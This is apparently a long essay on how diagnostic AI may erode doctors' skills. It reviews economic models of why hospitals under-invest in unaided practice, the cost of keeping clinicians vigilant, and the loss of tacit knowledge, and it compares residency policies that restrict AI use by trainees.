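Both of Bainbridge's lessons from 1983 apply here. As AI failures become rarer, maintaining doctors' skills costs an employer more and benefits it less, so the employer eventually stops paying for it.

That can happen while the AI still fails often. In the same example, the AI completes half the tasks correctly, and the employer expects it to fail 35 percent of the time in the next period. The employer gives full practice to workers who start below about 0.22 on the skill scale and none to those above about 0.29. The weakest workers get the most practice because they have the most to learn and their wages are lowest. If the employer instead expects a failure rate of 30 percent, nobody gets any practice. The drop is this sudden only because of the wage curve in the example, and a real hospital would probably cut back more gradually.

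By contrast, a more capable AI in the next period gives the employer no extra reason to build or abandon a backup, because when the AI is running and the worker is not involved, the output is the same however skilled the worker is. But in this model, only workers at or above the AI's level keep their skill without reducing the employer's output. Each improvement in the AI puts more workers below that level, where practicing does reduce output.

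The steep rise in the table's middle column depends on the assumption that people improve only if the AI sometimes fails. Singh and colleagues also consider people who learn from working alongside a functioning AI. If that were the only kind of learning, the engagement needed would be *γ* / (*φ* + *γ*), or 37.5 percent with the same rates, however reliable the AI became. Medicine is probably somewhere in between, because a trainee who searches the bowel, sees the software's box and later reads the laboratory report can also learn from a case in which the AI was right.

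*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) applies the original formula to radiology and concludes that engagement must be 92 percent when the AI fails in 10 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent in the table. Bauer's figure implies that skill fades nearly twice as fast, relative to learning, as in the example from Singh and colleagues. Neither paper measures how fast radiologists learn or forget, so the direction of the effect is much more believable than any of these percentages.

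### What it costs to keep people checking

A skilled doctor is unlikely to catch an AI's silent errors without a reason to look for them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rare.

Suppose, to simplify, that checking a case properly takes effort worth $1 to the doctor. The hospital can't observe the effort, so it pays a bonus whenever the final answer is right. A doctor who never checks still gets the bonus whenever the AI is right. If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 5 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in 0.5 percent of cases, the bonus has to be at least $200, and the hospital pays it on almost every case to prevent one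 error in 200.

The hospital would pay that much only if an average error cost it more than $40,000. But the check takes only $1 of effort, and the rest of the bonus just moves money from the hospital to the doctor, so the check is worth doing whenever an error causes more than $200 of harm. Even a hospital that counted every dollar of harm to its patients would therefore drop many checks worth making.

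According to Wharton, an employer in this position may delay adopting AI, rely on it completely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Oversight is cheaper if the AI's weaknesses are predictable, because people know where to look.

Hospitals rarely pay doctors per correct answer, and many doctors check the AI's work because they think they should. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, and the experiments on rare targets support that. Still, the contract in this example is unusually bad. A hospital could plant known errors among real cases and reward doctors for catching them, which would cost far less than paying for every correct result.

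### Gains now and losses later

An employer can also knowingly let skill decline. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a decision-maker who foresees the whole loss and chooses how much of a worker's job to give to AI. In their model, a worker who gives AI a share *u* of the work ends up with a fraction 1 − *u* of their potential skill, so using AI for half the work leaves them half as skilled as they could have been.

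In an example worked from Caosun and Aral's equations, with rates from one of their illustrations, an AI tool is moderately useful and helps experts and beginners equally. The worker starts at full skill, and the decision-maker discounts the future at 10 percent a year. The best choice is then to give the tool an eighth of the work. Output rises by 11 percent at once, but skill gradually falls by an eighth. After about seven years output drops below its original level, and it eventually settles 1.6 percent below that level. The decision-maker still prefers this to having no AI, because the gains come before the losses.

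This choice is hard to object to when workers make it for themselves, but it can become a problem when a manager makes it for them. In another of Caosun and Aral's examples, a manager who expects to stay three years gives AI 26 percent of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would give it 14 percent. The worker ends up with 75 percent of their potential skill instead of 86 percent. When this gap is large enough, the worker is worse off over a career than they would have been without AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap.

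A hospital may employ a trainee for only a few years of a career of thirty or more, so it has little stake in the trainee's later skill. Trainees have a longer view, but they don't necessarily act on it. Singh and colleagues cite work by Poulidis and colleagues in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood the long-term cost. In Caosun and Aral's model, workers who set their own AI use never fall into the trap, but only because the model assumes they have perfect foresight and self-control.

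Experience matters most when the tool replaces skill instead of building on it. Low-skilled workers then gain most from using it, so they use it more, lose skill and come to need it even more. Skilled workers gain little, use it rarely and keep practising. In one example, workers who start above a third of their potential skill end up fully skilled, and those who start below it lose all their skill. This is an extreme form of the first half of Sparrow and Hatherley's claim, with the pre-AI cohort above the threshold and beginners below it. Caosun and Aral expect such splits most in occupations where expertise takes a long time to build, and medicine is one of those.

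They list experienced doctors with diagnostic AI among the workers who gain in the long run, and entry-level financial analysts who draft with a chatbot among those who lose. Both are examples, not findings. Junior doctors who draft their notes and diagnoses with a chatbot seem closer to the analysts. The model doesn't include AI failures, so it leaves out the value of skill as a backup. Including that value would make the losses larger.

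*The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends this argument from single workers to whole organisations. In every scenario without an apprenticeship scheme, the manager valued the savings at more than ten times the measurable cost of lost skill. Wage savings looked equally good whether or not the organisation was still training successors. As with the accountants in the previous section, a hospital that judged AI by throughput and cost would see no difference between a department that could cope without the technology and one that could not.

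### Skills that benefit other employers

Doctors take their skills with them when they change jobs. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that employers in a competitive market won't pay for skills that are useful everywhere, because trained workers can leave or demand the full value of what they have learned. Workers pay instead by accepting lower wages during training.

Singh and colleagues add a second employer to their model so that workers can leave. Both employers pay the same wage for the same skill, so they compete by offering more practice. If workers don't care much about what they will learn, Becker's prediction holds and each employer provides less practice than it would if its workers couldn't leave. If workers care a lot, employers may offer practice just to attract them.

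An employer's reason for preserving skill affects who gets to practice. An employer that wants a cheap backup gives the most practice to its weakest workers. One that wants to attract people gives the most to those just below the AI's level, because involving them reduces output the least and extra skill raises their future wages the most. Hospitals that compete for trainees in this way would give the best ones plenty of cases to handle without AI and leave the weaker ones to rely on it. The best trainees would be well prepared for an AI outage, but the weaker ones would be on duty during outages too.

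In the paper's model, when workers are free to leave, employers offer more practice as AI becomes more capable, because people learn more when the AI is further ahead of them. Greater reliability can either increase or reduce the practice employers offer. In one example, they offer the most when the AI fails about half the time, a much higher failure rate than any hospital would accept.

An employer can also let its rival do the training. In another example, two employers are identical except that one gives its workers full practice and the other gives none. The one that gives none earns about 4 percent more per worker, because some of the workers its rival trained later move to it.

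Residency fits parts of this model well. Hospitals pay trainees similar salaries, and applicants care about what they will learn. But applicants can reward good training only if they can recognise it. A case log that records 300 colonoscopies without noting whether the AI software was on doesn't show how many the trainee performed without it. Public money helps with Becker's problem. In the United States, for example, the federal Medicare programme pays hospitals to train residents. But a hospital that receives a fixed sum per trainee gets the same amount however much the trainee relies on AI.

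### What juniors learn from routine work

Senior doctors know some things that are hard to write down, such as how a patient looks just before getting much worse. Economists call this tacit knowledge, and juniors learn it mostly by working beside people who have it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models what happens when machines take over the routine work that brings juniors and seniors together.

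Everyone in the model spends one period as a novice and one as an expert. Experts need routine tasks done and can use novices or machines. Novices meet a randomly chosen expert through each task they do. When they become experts, their skill equals that of the best expert they met or the quality of their own idea, whichever is higher. Novices who do fewer tasks therefore have fewer chances to meet an outstanding expert, so the next generation learns from less skilled experts.

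Novices value this contact, so they accept low wages to get it. But they have no savings, and a wage can't fall below zero. Once it reaches zero, novices can't offer anything more to get work, and experts choose between novices and machines by comparing the cost of machines with the trouble of supervising novices. If the cost of machines halves, experts give novices half as many tasks, however much the novices would have learned. People in the model also don't care about later generations. For these reasons, experts automate more junior work than would be best for society. If automation goes far enough, tacit knowledge is gradually lost and growth stops.

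Ide estimates the possible size of the effect for the US economy. If AI automates a share *a* of entry-level tasks, annual growth per person falls by about

102 × [1 − (1 − 0.42*a*)^(1/40)]

percentage points. The 0.42 comes from assuming that passing on tacit knowledge produces 65 percent of growth, and the 40 comes mostly from assuming that each career stage lasts 20 years. If AI automates 5 percent of tasks, growth falls by 0.05 points a year. A one-time productivity gain of 0.71 percent from AI would disappear within 15 years, and output would be 2.7 percent lower in 2100 than without AI. If AI automates 30 percent of tasks, growth falls by 0.35 points, a one-time gain of 7 percent lasts less than 20 years, and output in 2100 is 14 percent lower.

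Ide says this calculation is neither a formal calibration nor a forecast. It ignores the possibility that AI speeds up innovation, which could easily outweigh losses of this size. It also assumes that every task juniors do teaches them something. Automating tasks that teach nothing, such as chasing a missing fax, would save time without reducing anyone's skill.

One variation, which applies directly to the transition cohort, has AI displace novices for only 20 years before employers create new junior roles. Growth then recovers, but the stock of tacit knowledge stays permanently smaller, and this loss cancels the one-time gain from AI in both scenarios. In this model, a single poorly trained generation does lasting damage because it also trains the next one. Sparrow and Hatherley's argument doesn't include this link between generations, so each cohort's lost skill matters only for the failures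 that cohort faces.

Medicine differs from the model in ways that make training posts safer than entry-level jobs in an investment bank. Medical students can borrow, governments subsidise training, and hospitals can't replace a doctor's required years of residency with software. But a hospital can fill every post and still give trainees less time with its best doctors if those doctors finish their cases with AI instead of a resident. Ide cites Matthew Beane's research on robotic surgery, which let senior surgeons operate with much less help and left residents with less hands-on work. A chief of surgery told Beane that new surgeons "haven't had any experience doing it".

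In Ide's model, AI that advises people helps experts who learned too little as novices, which partly makes up for the lost contact. But novices who expect to have this help later have less reason to learn now.

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) applies Bainbridge's old worry to the whole economy. It argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from people who developed their judgment before AI existed, and that these gains may not last once those people retire.

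### Could the shared stock of knowledge shrink?

When a doctor investigates a puzzling case, the patient benefits. If the doctor also writes it up or mentions it to colleagues, others learn a little too. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this second benefit, which individuals have no reason to take into account.

In their model, good decisions need two kinds of knowledge. In medicine, general knowledge covers diseases and treatments, and specific knowledge covers the individual patient. Each is worth more when combined with the other. A person's effort produces both, but the person gains directly only from the specific knowledge. When AI gives accurate advice about each patient, people put less effort into understanding their cases because it is less worthwhile, and so they add less to shared general knowledge. The existing general knowledge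 also becomes less useful as new diseases and treatments appear.

Each decision to rely on the AI is sensible and gives patients at the time better care. Over many periods, though, the shared stock can shrink so far that even excellent advice about individual patients is worth little. Beyond a certain point, making the AI more accurate can therefore leave society worse off. This is the most direct theoretical challenge to the idea that lost skill matters less as AI improves.

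Complete collapse requires people's effort to be very sensitive to its rewards. In the model, a 1 percent fall in the reward would, in effect, have to cut effort by more than 4 percent. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this sensitivity, although the result depends on it. Doctors' effort is probably less sensitive than most people's, since they have to see their patients, pass examinations and answer for their mistakes.

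*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also disputes the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's role in designing proteins. In an extension of the model, AI generates some knowledge without human effort, so the stock of knowledge shrinks to a low level instead of disappearing. The more research AI can do by itself, the weaker the argument becomes, although medicine would still need people or sensors to notice what is happening to patients.

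In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that every generation in the model is identical and makes its choice alone, with no older people to teach the young. Robbins argues that including them would change the main results about stability. Teaching hospitals have many such people, so the criticism applies strongly to medicine. But Ide's model includes older experts, and knowledge can still be lost in it if AI separates them from the young.

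The MIT Stone Center draws a drastic conclusion from the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, describing a temporary halt to AI that gives individual advice and then a permanent cap on its accuracy. In medicine, that would mean knowingly giving some patients worse advice to benefit future ones, which few regulators or patients would accept. The model also implies that better sharing of what people learn always helps. Medicine already shares knowledge through journals, disease registries and meetings where doctors discuss cases that went wrong, and hospitals could protect these without making any AI system worse.

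### Harm that hospitals do not pay for

When AI fails and no doctor corrects the error, most of the harm falls on the patient. A hospital may lose a lawsuit or some of its reputation, but many injured patients never make a claim, and some never learn that anyone made a mistake.

The earlier worked example can show what difference this makes. In 100,000 cases, the missing skill caused 1,200 extra unrescued failures in the transition cohort and 350 in the AI-trained cohort. Suppose that each failure does $20,000 of harm, that the hospital pays a tenth of this, and that keeping the old skill would cost the hospital $2 million a year in slower work and extra training.

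| Cohort | Extra failures from lost skill | Total harm | Hospital's share | Does the hospital pay to keep the skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition | 1,200 | $24 million | $2.4 million | Yes |
| AI-trained | 350 | $7 million | $0.7 million | No |

The hospital is right that the loss matters less for the later cohort, since the harm has fallen by more than two thirds. But it still gives up the skill too early, because spending $2 million would prevent $7 million of harm. Even with the lower estimate of 150 extra failures, which allowed for skilled doctors missing rare errors, the harm is $3 million. Giving up the skill makes sense for society only when extra failures fall below 100 a year, but the hospital stops paying when they fall below 1,000. If it paid half of the harm instead of a tenth, it would keep paying for the skill until they fell below 200. If the skill becomes more expensive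 to keep as failures become rarer, as in the table at the start of this section, society's threshold and the hospital's both rise, so failures fall below them sooner.

Patients can't correct this by choosing hospitals whose doctors can manage without AI, because, as Bauer points out, they have no way to tell which hospitals those are. When AI makes every report look excellent, a patient can't see whether the radiologist who signed it would have caught an error. Bauer suggests that a provider could prove its skill by promising to pay more when something goes wrong. The promise costs a skilled provider less, because its staff correct more of the AI's failures.

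Whether such promises work depends on the law. Courts in some countries refuse to enforce agreed payments that look like penalties. If the state or an insurance pool covers the damages, the promise costs the provider little and so proves little. A national health service that trains doctors, employs them and treats the patients they harm has good reason to care about their later skill, but an individual hospital with pooled cover may have very little reason to. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, also concludes that liability law can at best reveal skill, and that someone must still provide the practice that builds it.

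Liability also affects the companies that make AI. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a manufacturer that chooses how accurate to make its AI and a user who chooses how much effort to put into the decision, when a mistake would hurt somebody else. Manufacturers would have less reason to prevent errors if the law put the whole cost on doctors, and doctors and hospitals would have less reason to look for errors if it put the whole cost on manufacturers.

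Whatever a hospital calculates for itself, an accrediting body can require a number of unaided cases, as the American one already does for keyhole operations. Every hospital then pays for the training, including those that would otherwise leave it to their rivals. But a fixed requirement can stay in place after it stops being worthwhile. In the example, once the extra failures drop below 100 a year, the rule costs more than the harm it prevents, and trainees could spend the time learning something else. A regulator would need to know how often the AI fails and how many of those failures doctors catch, and hospitals have little reason to collect either number unless required to.

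## Are some skills worth keeping even if AI never fails?

If an AI system never had an outage or made a silent error, doctors would never have to step in for it. Under assumption (E), that a skill is valuable only as a backup, they could then give up the skill without losing anything. Sparrow and Hatherley doubted this. Besides their practical worry about AI breaking down, they had a second worry, about cases where using a skill is valuable for its own sake or is tied to some other good. More reliable AI can't make up for that kind of loss.

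They give the example of a person whose AI does all their thinking about what to aim for in life, and argue that the AI would not make this person any better off. That is plausible, but choosing one's aims is very different from reading a heart tracing. They conclude that the second worry disappears if medicine is valuable only because it promotes health, but remains if parts of medicine, such as the chance to show care, are valuable in themselves.

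Arguments for keeping clinical skills even if AI never fails often mix three claims: that using the skill is good for the doctor, that doctors owe patients an explanation from someone who understands the decision, and that losing one skill damages a doctor's judgment elsewhere. Each claim needs different evidence and supports keeping different skills.

### Is using the skill good for the doctor?

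Sparrow and Hatherley cite a 2015 paper by the philosopher Shannon Vallor on "moral deskilling". *Rituals and Machines* (2019) explains that, in Vallor's account, becoming a good person is partly like learning a trade. People become patient or caring through repeated practice in particular activities, with feedback. If a machine takes over the activity, they lose that practice and may never develop the trait.

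One of Vallor's examples is robots that look after people who need care. A good carer has to know what would help and how to do it in a way that comforts the person, and carers learn this only from experience with patients. Vallor would let robots take over tasks that overburden human carers, as long as people still do enough of the caring to keep learning from it.

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that losing a skill can be bad in itself. Even if machines could make every beautiful and useful object, she writes, it would be "sad and regrettable" if people no longer could. She thinks moral skills have far more of this kind of value than craft skills do.

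Searching a bowel for adenomas looks like a craft, while listening to a frightened patient is a moral skill in Vallor's sense. Her argument therefore strongly supports keeping the skill of listening, but offers much weaker support for keeping the skill of searching. But doctors often practise both kinds of skill at once. A trainee taking a patient's history works out a diagnosis while learning how to get an embarrassed person to talk. Google's AMIE system already interviews patients, and if a hospital used such a system for its accuracy, its trainees would lose those conversations.

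The ethicist Charles Ess extends the worry to "no-skilling", in which people never get the chance to learn practical wisdom. No-skilling is the moral counterpart of never-skilling, and it reverses Sparrow and Hatherley's reassurance about later generations. The more reliable AI becomes, the more people will hand over the activities that teach practical wisdom, and the greater the loss will be. Vallor says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question, and the studies of doctors described so far measured detection and diagnosis, not patience or tact.

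Sparrow and Hatherley also cite Danaher's *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), but it supports them less than the citation suggests. The paper covers only personal uses of AI, such as budgeting or sending messages to a partner, and finds no decisive objection to them. Danaher usefully distinguishes tasks that matter for their result, such as dividing a restaurant bill, which a machine may as well do, from tasks that may matter because someone consciously does them, such as telling a partner "I love you". He would avoid AI help when a task is valuable in itself, handing it over would probably weaken abilities well beyond that task, and the practical benefit is slight.

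A flawless diagnostic AI doesn't meet the last condition, because its benefit to patients is large. Danaher's closing advice is a little stricter, saying that people should probably cultivate their own ability to do a task if it is valuable mainly in itself. But doctors can do that without testing the ability on patients.

Danaher also points out that experts do much of their work without conscious thought. A dermatologist who has seen thousands of moles may recognise a melanoma before starting to reason about it. If a skill is valuable because it involves conscious engagement, this expert has already lost much of that value, even without using AI. A defender of skill could reply that experts control their own habits, but Danaher doubts this reply works, since many habits also come from outside pressures.

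### What do doctors owe their patients?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Sparrow and Hatherley accept that, if only health outcomes matter, an accurate AI that nobody can explain is no worse than such a drug. But patients also want to make their own choices, or at least share in them. They need to know the reasons and value judgments behind a doctor's recommendation. If a hospital gives a scarce treatment to one patient and not another, respecting the second patient requires a reason that they could at least recognise as relevant.

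This is a good argument for AI that can explain itself, but a weaker one for keeping doctors who can do the task unaided. Even a superb radiologist can't say how an opaque program reached its answer, only give independent reasons for agreeing with it. A general practitioner can explain a biopsy result without being able to read the slide, but has to understand the disease and the options. Trainees could fail to learn this too, but it is a different skill from the one the AI replaced.

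Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2025), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, answer the charge that preferring explainable AI to more accurate AI is a "lethal prejudice". They defend the preference on practical grounds, arguing that doctors may prefer systems they can understand and that patients get no benefit from a system doctors won't use. This argument could weaken over time, because doctors who have trusted opaque systems since medical school may not share the preference.

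Accountability doesn't clearly require the old skill either. Sparrow and Hatherley compare an AI system to a cancer drug. The treating doctor is responsible for acting on its output, and blame for a bad result depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the AI. The doctor therefore has to know how well the AI works for the kind of patient being treated, but doesn't have to be able to make the diagnosis alone. They also say that doctors will be obliged to defer to machines whenever this produces better outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to keep practising unaided on patients.

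Their case is strongest for questions about what a patient should want, such as whether to pursue a longer life at the risk of losing dignity. In 2019 they wrote that machines would not be able to reason about such things for the foreseeable future. That prediction now looks weak, since chatbots discuss these questions fluently. They also argue that people must stand behind their moral advice before anyone should take it seriously, and that machines can't do this. This argument is stronger, and it would apply even to an AI that never made a diagnostic error.

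### Does losing one skill damage others?

If losing one skill makes doctors worse at other work, assumption (E) is false even for someone who cares only about health. Suppose an AI system reads every chest X-ray perfectly, but doctors who never learned to read X-rays misjudge 2.5 percent of their breathless patients instead of 2 percent. That is 500 extra errors per 100,000 such patients. The argument works only while there are tasks that AI doesn't do well, but for now there are many.

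Educators often make this argument in terms of "adaptive expertise". Doctors with routine expertise handle familiar cases quickly, and those with adaptive expertise can also rework what they know when a case doesn't fit. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, fear that trainees who get fewer chances to solve problems will do well only in familiar situations with good support, and will struggle when a case is ambiguous. Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine*, report a similar concern that doctors may not fully develop advanced skills if AI does basic tasks such as interviewing patients.

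Neither article has new data, and El Tarhouny and Farghaly acknowledge that systematic evidence is limited. Danaher asks for such evidence from Nicholas Carr, who has warned that automation weakens thinking. To object to AI assistance in general, Carr would have to show that the damage spreads beyond the automated task. In one experiment Carr cites, people who had solved a logic puzzle without on-screen hints remembered how to solve it better eight months later than people who had been given hints, but this effect concerned the same puzzle. The evidence of wider damage that Danaher discusses comes from people who live and work among constant distractions, which is a different problem.

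The programming experiment described earlier comes a little closer. Programmers with an AI assistant fell furthest behind the others on questions about finding errors, which suggests that writing code helps people learn to check it. But writing and checking code were both part of learning the same software library. In a medical experiment, one group of trainees would use AI for chest X-rays while another read them unaided. Researchers would then compare how well both groups examined breathless patients without any X-ray. The patients should include some unusual cases, because those are where adaptive expertise ought to make a difference.

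In *Ontological deskilling*, Germenis (2026) describes a problem that practice without AI might not fix. Doctors keep their skill, but medicine changes the disease categories it was built on. For example, sensitive tests can find traces of cancer in patients whose blood cancer is in remission by the usual criteria. These patients haven't relapsed, but their results aren't clean either. A doctor who learned to sort patients into "ill" and "in remission" may still do that as well as ever but not know what to tell these patients.

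Germenis says that practising without AI restores a lost skill, but in this case doctors still have the skill, and it no longer fits. They still need to learn the old categories, because without learning them they can't see where the categories fail. Germenis also wants doctors to understand that categories change and serve different purposes. For example, a category that predicts who will respond to a drug may not explain why a patient feels ill.

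Germenis expects the mismatch to affect senior doctors most, because their fluency keeps them from noticing it. Doctors trained before AI, who are supposed to be the safeguard while it is unreliable, would then be the most exposed. The argument is conceptual, and Germenis says the effect will vary between fields and still needs study. But Germenis does identify work that would remain even if AI never failed. When a test correctly reports traces of cancer, someone still has to decide with the patient what to do about them.

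### The case for letting a skill go

Patients go to doctors to get well or suffer less, not to help doctors flourish. When obstetricians gave up most vaginal breech births, they lost a demanding skill, and far fewer babies died. Few people would want to reverse that change in practice for the obstetricians' sake.

*The Promise and Perils of AI in Medicine* concedes that a patient could reasonably prefer a cold machine that cures to a kind doctor who might not. Sparrow and Hatherley answer that patients are unlikely to face such a stark choice, because people may be more willing to follow advice from a doctor who seems to care about them. But in this argument, a doctor's caring matters because of its results, which researchers could measure and a machine might one day match.

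According to *Rituals and Machines*, if machines do a job better and people prefer them, defending the human role as valuable in itself looks "luddite and ad hoc". The paper still supports preserving moral skills, but not necessarily the jobs in which people now learn them.

Doctors could also exercise care and wisdom in other tasks. A review of Vallor's later book *Technology and the Virtues* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that technology has always shaped how people exercise their virtues. For example, steering a canoe by starlight takes a different form of courage than flying as an airline passenger. Danaher quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who argued in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of things people can do without thinking, which saves thought for decisive moments. Doctors who no longer have to search scans could give more thought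 to their patients.

In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), Vallor doubts that this will happen by itself. Automation has eventually created richer fields for human expertise in the past, but current technical, political and economic conditions may break that pattern. Sparrow and Hatherley also suspect that hospitals will use any time saved to see more patients. These concerns are good reasons for hospitals to protect time for conversation, but they don't justify making doctors keep searching scans.

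Nurses may also provide some of the care. Sparrow and Hatherley expect AI to take over doctors' work long before nurses' work, because machines handle data more easily than they work alongside people. If nurses go on caring for patients, much of the loss falls on doctors, who may find their work less satisfying. Doctors' satisfaction matters, but it doesn't justify giving patients worse treatment. If AI never fails, the case for letting doctors lose craft skills such as searching a scan is persuasive, unless losing them damages other skills.

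### A patient with slightly worse odds

Suppose detection software for colonoscopy never fails. Of every 100 patients, 30 have an adenoma, and a doctor finds all 30 with the software on and 27 with it off. The hospital asks each doctor to do 50 colonoscopies a year unaided, so each misses about 1.5 extra adenomas a year. If one in 20 of these would become cancer before the patient's next colonoscopy, the policy leads to about one extra cancer per doctor every 13 years. The added risk for each patient examined unaided is about 1 in 670.

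Someone who thinks medicine exists only to improve health can't allow this unless the practice makes the doctor better at other work. If the doctor sees 1,000 other patients a year, the practice would have to prevent about one equally serious harm for every 13,000 of those patients. An effect that small is quite possible, but a study would need a very large number of patients to detect it.

Vallor's argument about moral skills gives the policy little support, because searching the bowel wall is mostly a technical skill. In *Carebots and Caregivers*, Vallor asks people to consider what carers gain from giving care, as well as how it affects the people they care for. Under the policy, the doctor gets most of the benefit while the patient bears all of the risk. A patient who knew the risk could still agree, much as patients agree to let students examine them.

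Under the duty to explain, the hospital can't switch the software off without telling the patient, but neither that duty nor Danaher's advice to cultivate valuable abilities requires the hospital to switch it off. Doctors could practise on recorded examinations, or search a stretch of bowel themselves and then let the software check it before they move on. Either method would give them much of the practice at little or no risk to the patient.

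The answer is different if the skill is talking with a patient about whether to have more chemotherapy. Suppose an AI system always recommends the treatment that gives the longest survival, and patients who discuss it with a doctor live two weeks less on average because more of them decline treatment. If those patients understood the choice and preferred to spend their remaining time at home, the doctor helped them get what they wanted, even though a hospital that counted only survival would conclude that the conversations did harm. Even someone who thinks medicine exists only for the benefit of patients would then have a reason to keep training doctors who can have that conversation.

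## What should each generation of doctors practise without AI?

At the conference that Tanner reported on, Eric Poon of Duke Health asked, "what are the skills that we need to retain?" Doctors can't retain all of them. Practising reading scans by eye takes up time that trainees could spend learning other things, and some old skills are no longer very useful.

### A test for choosing skills

Sparrow and Hatherley considered how likely AI is to break down and for how long, how urgent the task is, and what alternatives remain. A hospital deciding which skills to keep also has to ask how fast each skill fades and what resources practising it takes. It should ask these questions about silent errors as well as outages, because a team elsewhere can take over during an outage but can't suspect an error in a case it never sees.

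By this test, every doctor who treats emergencies should be able to recognise a heart attack on a heart tracing. The patient can't wait for an outage to end, which can take days, and specialists elsewhere can't read every tracing if a whole region loses its AI at once. Practice is easy to arrange because hospitals have plenty of old tracings.

An example with invented figures shows how the time spent practising might compare with the benefit. Suppose 10,000 doctors see 200,000 patients a year whose tracings show a heart attack, and the AI is unavailable for 0.1 percent of them, or 200 patients. If doctors recognise 80 percent of these heart attacks with practice and 30 percent without it, practice helps 100 patients a year. At five hours of practice per doctor per year, that is 500 hours for each patient helped, and a hospital might reasonably decide that the benefit doesn't justify the time.

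But suppose the AI also silently misses 2 percent of heart attacks, or about 4,000 patients, and practice raises the share of these that doctors catch by 25 percentage points, roughly the gap between the most and least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. Practice then helps another 1,000 patients, and the practice time per patient helped drops to about 45 hours. Most of the benefit in this example comes from catching silent errors, although people usually cite outages as the reason to keep a backup.

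Estimating a child's bone age is a skill that a few specialists could keep for everyone. To investigate a growth problem, a doctor compares an X-ray of the child's hand with reference images, and software can now do this too. The result can usually wait, so a hospital can send the image elsewhere to be read. The child's doctor can also check the result against the child's growth record. A small regional team could read the X-rays during an outage and check a sample of the software's results every month for unnoticed errors, so other doctors would not need to practise the skill.

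Everyone who does colonoscopies needs to be able to search the bowel for adenomas without AI, at least until the software rarely misses anything a person would have seen. If the software misses a growth, the doctor holding the camera is usually the only person who can find it. Outages alone would suggest that few doctors need the skill, because most patients can come back another day.

How fast a skill fades is the least certain part of the test. The airline pilots in the simulator study retained their ability to control the aircraft better than the thinking that goes with it, so diagnosis may need more frequent practice than handling a camera. A hospital could guess how often doctors need to practise, test them without AI after three, six and twelve months, and adjust the schedule.

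### Checks and refreshers for experienced doctors

Doctors in the pre-AI cohort already have the skill, so a hospital first needs to find out whether they are losing it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends such checks in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, December 2025). Ninety-two percent of its panel of endoscopists and engineers agreed that hospitals should monitor measures such as the ADR before, during and after they introduce AI. If the results get worse, a hospital could consider removing the software. The curriculum also suggests that a "washout" period without AI might be necessary to see how it has affected doctors' own ability. The Norwegian trial followed much the same plan.

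The panel found no prospective studies that would let it grade the evidence, so the six statements are expert opinion. The monitoring is also difficult to do for a single doctor. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 820 of that doctor's unaided colonoscopies from before AI and another 820 from after, which is more than all 19 Polish doctors did together. A hospital can therefore detect a decline across a large department, but it will rarely be able to tell which doctors are getting worse.

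Recorded examinations can test one doctor much faster, because the hospital knows where the growths are. If a doctor spots 80 percent of them at first, about 120 clips in each test would be enough to detect a fall to 64 percent. The hospital should mix in clips that contain no growth, and use new clips each time so that nobody remembers the answers. Such a test can't measure how well a doctor exposes the folds of the bowel, and people probably look harder when they know they are being tested.

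The right refresher depends on what has gone wrong. If a doctor has only become less attentive, seeing their own unaided results may be enough. If their score is still low at the next test, they probably need practice with feedback. Switching the software off on some days may not prevent a decline, since the Polish centres already did that and still saw one.

### Unaided cases and staged access for trainees

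The simplest rule for trainees is a minimum number of cases without AI. Nobody knows what the number should be. The 500 supervised colonoscopies required in Kraków are only a rough guide, because half of the trainees there did theirs with AI. A fixed number is easy to enforce if case logs record whether the AI was on, but a trainee can complete the cases without learning much from them, so a training programme should also require a test without AI.

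A programme can also withhold AI until trainees have learned the basics. Ninety-three percent of the European panel agreed that doctors who use AI in endoscopy need basic competence in standard procedures. But Mori and colleagues make no recommendation on whether trainees should use AI from the start or learn the basics first, because there is too little evidence.

Some residency programmes have set rules anyway, mostly about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Writing the note makes a trainee decide what matters and why. The University of Toronto's *DFCM Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Policy for Post-Graduate Education* is the strictest of the three policies below. The other two are Queen's Family Medicine's *Use of AI Scribes by Resident Trainees Policy* (2026), also from Canada, and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Graduate Medical Education* (2026),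 from Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU).

| Programme | What trainees may use |
|---|---|
| University of Toronto (family medicine) | No AI for notes, lists of possible diagnoses or treatment plans; AI scribes only in the final six months, with approval |
| Queen's Family Medicine | No AI scribes in months 1–12; drafts that the trainee checks and edits in months 13–18; full use with oversight in months 19–24 |
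| OHSU | Each programme may withhold approved AI tools until a trainee reaches set milestones |

OHSU's approach fits the purpose best because trainees learn at different speeds. Queen's goes mainly by months of training, although trainees on remedial plans are not allowed to use scribes at all.

No trial has compared trainees under these rules with trainees who had AI from the start. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) base their argument for writing first partly on the "generation effect", the finding that people learn information better when they produce it than when they review it. They say researchers still have to establish when trainees should switch to editing AI drafts.

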